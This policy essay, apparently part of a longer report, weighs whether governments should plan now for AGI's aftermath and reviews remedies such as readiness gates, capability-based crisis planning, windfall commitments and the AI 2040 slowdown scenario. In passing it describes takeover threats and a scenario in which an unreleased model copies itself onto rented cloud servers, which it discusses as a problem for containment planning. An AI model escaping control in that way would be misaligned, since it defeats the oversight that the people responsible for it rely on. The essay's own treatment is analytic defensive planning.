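The importance of starting conditions is a reason to begin planning for AI early. Jay Garner could not have made Iraq prosperous and democratic in his eight weeks, but a government preparing for AGI can change some of its own starting conditions, for example by repairing an unemployment system that pays people months late. If those conditions largely determine the outcome, governments have the most influence in the years before AGI arrives. This argument applies evidence from coups and invasions to labor markets, so a cautious reader may not want to rely on it heavily.

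### The case for waiting

One argument for postponing planning is that forecasts have a poor record. When many observers lost confidence in rapid AI progress after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* asked how reliable their evidence could be if one product changed their minds. Long-range forecasts are even less reliable. Anyone who tried in 1925 to prepare for the next hundred years would have missed most of what mattered.

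Outdated plans can also do harm, as JCS 1067 did in occupied Germany. A government that wrote its unemployment policy in 2026 for the jobs it expected AI to take might be just as wrong, and the program's staff and supporters would resist changing it.

The argument for waiting is strongest if AI becomes a better planner than people. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse describe how a sceptic could make this argument. The sceptic could reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, making all other preparation pointless, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems, so only alignment needs work now. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticize this argument but agree with part of it. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, for example, paying people to search harder today achieves little,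 because AI's results will soon far exceed theirs.

Others would hand over much more. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a post by the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that people should entrust most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* expresses strong interest in automating "macrostrategy" (research on the biggest strategic questions). AI's forecasting has also improved quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that expert forecasters still beat the best language models, but by summer 2026 a team of the best AI systems had tied statistically with a team of professionals, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). Those questions covered only a few months, while a new constitution has to last for decades.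 Still, if the trend continues, a month of human planning now may be worth less than an hour of AI planning in 2030.

### What happens before the help arrives

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that the difficulties may come first. They think AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People and institutions do not speed up, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

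Some dangers could arrive when AI is powerful enough to cause them but not yet good enough to manage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is a group of people using AI to seize a government. They expect this to happen before AI takes over by itself, because seizing power is easier with help from powerful people. Once the group controlled the strongest AI, nobody else could use it to restore the old constitution.

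Some opportunities also close early because the first rules tend to last. Countries are likely to make major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly sixty years. The norms countries are now setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later.

Other work takes years no matter how good the advice is. Diplomats have to negotiate treaties, officials must learn the subject, and politicians usually serve out their terms. During the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the first vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. Even with a superintelligent adviser, the agency would have had to wait unless somebody had changed the rule beforehand.

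Fair bargains may also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each expected a one-in-five chance of controlling all the world's resources. Both would probably prefer a guaranteed fifth, because the first fifth would improve their citizens' lives far more than the last. They could therefore agree to share in advance, but once one of them had won, it would have little reason to agree.

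But the winner might break the agreement, as the United States did when it stopped sharing atomic information with Britain in 1946. An agreement made before anyone knows who will win needs enforcement that still works after the winner is known. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that a binding deal is possible in principle.

Even if planning is left to AI, people have to make some decisions first. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions only to systems that are aligned and well tested, so someone has to decide which tests are good enough. Developers also have to decide what an AI system should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. They can't leave this question to the system, because its answer would depend on how they had trained it.

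### Preparing now or later, in numbers

Suppose a government can prepare for some question now at a cost of 10. There is a 60 percent chance that its plan will prove irrelevant, in which case it wastes the 10 but loses nothing else. If the government waits, it will learn whether the plan is relevant, and better tools will cut the cost of preparing to 2. But there is a 30 percent chance that by then it will be too late to prepare. If it is too late and the plan would have been relevant, the government loses 100.

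Waiting causes no loss in the 60 percent of cases where the plan would have been irrelevant. In the other 40 percent, the average loss is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 2, or 31.4. The average loss across all cases is 0.4 × 31.4, or about 12.6. The government should therefore prepare now, even though its plan will probably turn out to be useless.

The table gives the average cost of waiting under other assumptions. Preparing now is better wherever the figure is above 10.

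| Chance that the opportunity closes | Plan 30% likely to be irrelevant | Plan 60% likely to be irrelevant | Plan 90% likely to be irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 42.6 | 24.3 | 6.1 |

Poor forecasts justify waiting only if the plan is very unlikely to be relevant, the opportunity is likely to stay open, or the potential loss is small enough. In the original example, if the loss were 50 instead of 100, the expected loss from waiting would fall to about 6.6, and the government should wait.

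The calculation also changes if an early plan does damage. If undoing an irrelevant plan costs another 5, preparing now costs 13 on average, and waiting is slightly better.

A third option may cost less than either. If the government could spend 3 now to cut the chance of the opportunity closing from 30 percent to 5 percent, it could put off the rest of the work at an average total cost of about 5.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest something like this for space. Countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, and decide how to govern other stars when they have better advice.

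### If AI spreads like electricity

People who expect AI to spread slowly would think it much less likely that opportunities will close soon. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they do not deny that it could eventually transform society. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

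Narayanan has some evidence from his own field. In a note on Anthropic's progress, he observes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need software engineers, they release products only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are much better off. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel likewise finds in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. About a quarter of US businesses used AI by December 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

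On this view, governments can handle the aftermath as they handled earlier technologies, by watching what happens and changing laws as they go. If so, they would not need a grand plan, but they would still have plenty of ordinary planning to do. Narayanan himself expects jobs to change radically and people to need a lot of help adapting.

Narayanan also makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He and Kapoor want early warning systems in place before it starts. Recursive self-improvement looks less remote than it did when they first wrote about it in 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the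 research. People were still part of that research, so it was not yet the kind of self-improvement that worries Narayanan.

Slow adoption also weakens the argument for waiting until AI can help with planning. If AI takes decades to change the economy because people are slow to trust it and reorganize around it, governments may be just as slow to trust it with their planning. Waiting makes most sense if AI becomes an excellent planner soon but changes everything else slowly, and least sense if the economy changes before officials have an AI adviser they trust or before their privacy and procurement rules let them use one.

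### Which questions can wait

| Question | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which possible drugs to test | Mostly | AI will probably search much faster than people |
| How to regulate nanotechnology | Mostly, if a few people learn the subject now | It will probably arrive late |
| What tax rates to set after AGI | Yes | They depend on whose income falls and by how much |
| How to stop a small group from seizing power with AI | No | The danger may come before the help, and likely winners will resist limits later |
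| How the United States and China would share the gains | No | The winner will have little reason to share |
| Who may use resources in space | No | Early agreements could last for decades |
| When an AI system should refuse a leader's order | No | Developers settle this when they train it |

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for most of these answers, though people who expect slow change would doubt the urgency of some of them. The row on taxes is an inference from the same reasoning, and it shows that a question can be partly urgent. A finance ministry doesn't need to choose a tax rate in 2026 for an economy that nobody can describe. But to choose one later, it will need to know what people in each occupation earned before AI changed their work, and it won't be able to collect those figures later if it doesn't collect them now.

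## Remedies and the evidence for them

The seven remedies below are meant to get people to work on the questions that can't wait, since knowing which ones they are isn't enough. Nobody has run a controlled trial of any of them on a real aftermath, so the evidence comes from the historical cases, a few laboratory experiments and the AI companies' short experience with their own safety rules.

### An owner with authority and money

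Making someone responsible for planning addresses the bureaucratic problem, in which each office expects another to start. The Army's preparations for occupying Germany are the best evidence that this works. The planner also needs senior leaders to take an interest, and the best evidence for this is Donald Rumsfeld's lack of interest in postwar Iraq. Protecting the planner's position by law gives it only limited security. Congress made the State Department's stabilization office permanent, but the Trump administration dismantled its successor.

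When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California required its nonprofit parent to keep a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release. It can do this even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. Kolter testified in a lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance.

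Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported this testimony but found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit had plenty of money, with a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, and it had hired people to give grants. The committee also has authority only over "safety and security". OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it reads those words, but they probably don't cover AI's effects on jobs such as accounting.

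### Working backward from the end state

Planners who work backward start with the lasting condition they want and ask what would have to be in place before it, repeating the question until they reach something they can do now. Suppose a government wants anyone who loses a job to AI to receive money within four weeks. It would need a payment system that can handle several times the usual number of claims. Before building that system, it would need a law on who qualifies and where the money comes from. To write the law, it would need figures on what people in each occupation earn, which it could collect this year.

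Planning backward from the end is meant to counter the neglect that comes from distance in time. If Aaron Rapport is right that leaders think abstractly about the last step in a sequence, making them work out that step first should help. *Backward planning* offers some experimental support. People who planned a task from its end expected it to take longer than people who planned forward did, and they seemed to pay more attention to obstacles. In one of the four experiments, their predictions were also less over-optimistic. However, the tasks were ordinary ones such as schoolwork, which are very different from governing a country.

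The method failed in Iraq. American doctrine already told planners to begin with the end state, and they wrote one down, but nobody worked back from "a durable, secure and stable Iraq" to the need for soldiers to guard the ministries. Henry Morgenthau's plan for Germany failed for a different reason: it started from a clear aim but left out how Germans would make a living. AI planners face an additional problem because the heads of the leading companies haven't agreed on what human control should mean.

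### Readiness gates

American coal mining has had a readiness gate since 1977. Before a company can get a permit for a surface mine, it must submit a plan for restoring the land and post a bond to pay for the work. Without the rule, the company could take the coal and leave other people with the ruined land. AI developers have the same incentive problem with unemployment. The rule works only if the money is available, but some states let large companies simply promise to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

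A gate also fails if nobody has written down what must be ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the safeguards for models with "Critical" abilities to a later update, which the company intended to make before any model got that far. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classed Astra as critical in cyber operations without having made the update, and had to improvise. The gate had some effect, since OpenAI slowed training and wrote stricter rules, but the staff who were supposed to check the preparations found that there were none.

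No AI company has a rule for holding back a safe model because of its effects on society, but OpenAI has come closer to describing one since 2023. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve "serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". Societal problems go beyond anything in the safety reviews. But this is a forecast and not a rule, because it doesn't list the problems or assign anyone to decide when they are solved. A real rule might require a developer to give finance ministries a model's test results on office work six months before release if the model can do most of that work. Because developers compete, a government would have to impose such a rule on all of them at once.

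### Exercises and organized doubt

Day-after exercises and red teams are remedies for overconfidence and are good at finding gaps. Participants in Jay Garner's rehearsal found that Baghdad would lack police, and RAND's players found that there were no plans for switching off rogue machines. It probably matters that the players have to act. Students in the planning-fallacy experiments stopped being too optimistic only when they had to connect what they remembered with their current assignment.

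The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a method that needs only a writer. In "scenario scrutiny", people who propose a policy write a detailed and plausible story of how it succeeds. The project thinks most proposals fail this test, and suspects that this is why advocates so rarely try it on their own ideas.

When exercises fail, it is usually because nobody acts on the findings afterward, as happened to Garner. Organizations could reduce this risk by holding an exercise only if someone with authority over the plan attends and has to reply to the findings in writing by a set date. This would combine the exercise with a planning owner, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works.

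### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's planners had not anticipated a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) conclude from cases like this, in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, that governments should work out what they would need to be able to do across many different AI crises, instead of preparing for whichever one looks most likely. Defense and emergency planners already work this way.

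The method starts with a library of nearly thirty scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only the crises they already had in mind, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features for each kind and looked for scenarios with every combination of them. For cyberattacks, the features were whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability and whether the AI acts without human approval.

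The method then lists 65 capabilities, each pairing an action, such as detecting, verifying, containing or restoring, with a target, such as computing hardware, AI models or infrastructure. For each capability in a given scenario, raters judge whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could do it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how much it would help and how much damage it would do. Finally, the government chooses a rule for deciding what to fund. It might prefer capabilities that help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, or only those it would need in the very worst ones.

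Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, one of the paper's examples, and the raters are assessing the capability to cut off computing power. They start from the point when somebody has noticed the copy, agreed that it is dangerous and found out where it is running, because officials couldn't use the capability before then. Cutting off the machines might stop the model if it hasn't spread to another provider, but it might also shut down hospitals that rent computers from the same company. The raters then ask whether a government could improvise the shutdown before matters got worse. It would need an official with the legal power to order it and someone at the cloud company who can be reached at night. If those arrangements don't exist, making them is a task for now, and the raters can conclude this without estimating how likely the escape is.

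The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so they treat their rankings as tentative. They judged that a government would usually be unable to improvise 12 of the 13. In some scenarios about loss of control, it would need 12 of them at once. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries placed near the top under almost every ranking rule, which suggests that a government could start with these before deciding which risks worry it most. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems in 32 percent.

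None of the 13 capabilities was indispensable in the scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". Mengesha and colleagues suggest that either their list has a gap or the problem is not an emergency. Both may be true, since most of their actions come from emergency response, and a success leaves nothing to contain. The list could include slower capabilities. For example, the ability to pay millions of people an income at short notice would be useful whether AI, a pandemic or a banking crisis had put them out of work.

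Capability-based planning is a remedy for overconfidence in a single forecast, and it answers the objection that the future of AI is too uncertain to plan for. It can still go wrong if too many of the scenarios involve the same kind of threat. The US Department of Homeland Security based its capability list on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list continued to reflect those scenarios long after the threats had changed. The method also doesn't show whether a government already has a capability or when it should pay for one. Someone also has to be responsible for the planning. Britain assessed 23 of its general response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues found no office responsible for working out what AI would require.

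### Promises made before anyone has won

Fair bargains are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. They also make winning less valuable, which weakens the incentive to hurry.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case. In principle, this removes the worst temptation for a developer in second place, which is to skip precautions to catch up. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve its help.

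Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made keeping this promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he isn't a neutral witness.

The promise is still formally in place. The attorneys general required the restructured company to use the charter's principles, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general could perhaps object if OpenAI openly abandoned the charter. Desmarais (2026) noted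 in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that OpenAI's April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it.

Another promise was that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) noticed that this clause appeared to end on April 27, about four months before Greg Brockman announced that AGI had arrived.

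The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a contract in which an AI developer agrees to give away part of any profits that exceed a substantial share of the world's output, such as 1 percent. That share is now over $1 trillion a year. If a clause took 20 percent of everything above $1 trillion, a company that earned $3 trillion would give away $400 billion, and a company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. Signing is cheap for a company that thinks it has a 1 percent chance of ever earning $3 trillion in a year, because its expected payment for such a year is only $4 billion.

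A clause like this might also slow the race slightly. In the earlier model of two rivals with 100 points each, a winner-take-all prize of 140 leads each rival to spend 80 points on speed. If the winner had to give 60 of the prize to people outside the race, each would spend 60 points on speed.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors could lawfully sign such a contract and that courts could enforce it. A company might still avoid paying by moving its profits to an affiliate that had not signed. A company that earned several percent of the world's output might also be powerful enough to get the law changed. No leading developer seems to have adopted the clause.

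OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, under which it capped its investors' profits and was to send everything above the caps to the nonprofit. The restructuring removed the caps and gave the nonprofit 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, along with a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The new terms are probably better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but they could be much worse if profits become enormous, which is the case the caps were meant for. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the right to more shares gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, although its committee is supposed to stop unsafe releases.

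OpenAI made all these promises when AGI was a distant prospect, and it gave up or stopped repeating them as the money grew.

### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most ambitious remedy is to slow the whole AI race. On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed story of how the United States and China might do this. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. They expect superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, but in their story it arrives in 2040. Unlike most AI policy proposals, *AI 2040* continues past the arrival of superintelligence and describes who governs and how people live.

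In the story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029. They license all sales of AI chips and move existing chips into data centers that both sides can inspect. Research becomes public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can destroy the other's computing power if the other cheats, but would lose its own in return. Companies keep training new models under a limit on how capable the models can be, which the two governments raise together.

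*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, describes a scenario in which AI development stops in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. For several years, millions or even billions of AI systems work on alignment and other problems inside sealed data centers, while people and other AI systems watch them. They also take over most office work, and governments respond with a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. In about 2040, when everyone in the scenario is convinced that the systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make ordinary policy, and the AI systems begin to build superintelligence.

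The plan avoids a longer delay because the deal isn't expected to last. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a country would need more than a decade to build a decisive AI with the chips that stayed hidden. Training also gets cheaper, so scattered groups might eventually manage it without a large data center.

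This scenario depends on many assumptions. China has to want a deal because it is behind, and the sealed data centers have to hold systems as clever as the best human experts. Those systems must then solve alignment before the agreement breaks down. The scenario also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would.

One objection is that the two governments have no agreed way to settle disputes. In the story, a Chinese company learns in 2031 how to make AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents shout at and threaten each other until they agree. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that neither country would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. One of the story's authors replied that even a loosely organized deal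 would be better than the present race, and invited suggestions. The reply is fair, but the lack of a way to settle disputes is still a serious problem. Even the officials preparing for Iraq, who were all on the same side, left open who would decide the hardest question.

According to the same critique, China probably wouldn't feel the need for a deal, since its models are only about eight months behind and it leads in batteries, electricity and robots. The critique also warns that if most of the economy runs on AI and governments can inspect nearly all AI computing, they can inspect nearly everything people do. The plan includes some privacy protections, but a government could drop them and keep the rest of the plan.

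Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects other objections. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers, and he would prefer to shut development down. Ramez Naam considers the restrictions authoritarian despite the intentions behind them. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell its goals from its forecasts.

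The deepest disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming soon. If it isn't, the plan would require large sacrifices to prevent something that was not going to happen. Vitalik Buterin, who is unsure, suggested that both camps put off the decision but agree in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, since people have ignored earlier alarms about AI. Waiting for 25 percent unemployment would also mean starting to prepare for it only after it had arrived.

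There is little practical evidence about slowing down. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 show that one company can stop briefly, but no rival governments have agreed to slow AI development together. Slowing down also addresses only one cause of neglect, the lack of time. After the Trinity test, the United States gave up on an atomic agreement well before the Soviet Union had a bomb. A government that gained ten years on AI would still need someone responsible for the plan and someone to challenge it.

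### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Tried or only proposed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning owner | Bureaucracy | Tried in Germany, in Iraq and, for safety, at OpenAI | The owner lacks interest, staff or power over others |
| Planning backward | Distance in time | Tried in military planning; few examples for life after AGI | Nobody agrees on the end state, or nobody works back to specific tasks |
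| Readiness gate | Incentives | Tried for coal mines and AI safety; not for AI's effects on society | The requirements are vague, or a rival has no gate |
| Exercises and challenge | Overconfidence | Tried often | Nobody has to act on the findings |
| Capability-based planning | Overconfidence in one forecast | Tried in defense and emergency planning; only a small pilot for AI | The scenarios are lopsided or out of date |
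| Early promises | Incentives | OpenAI's charter promise made but never used, and its profit caps removed; Windfall Clause only proposed | Nobody outside the company can enforce them |
| Slowing the race | Incentives, especially competition | Tried briefly by one company; a US-China deal only proposed | Rivals don't join, or nobody uses the extra time |
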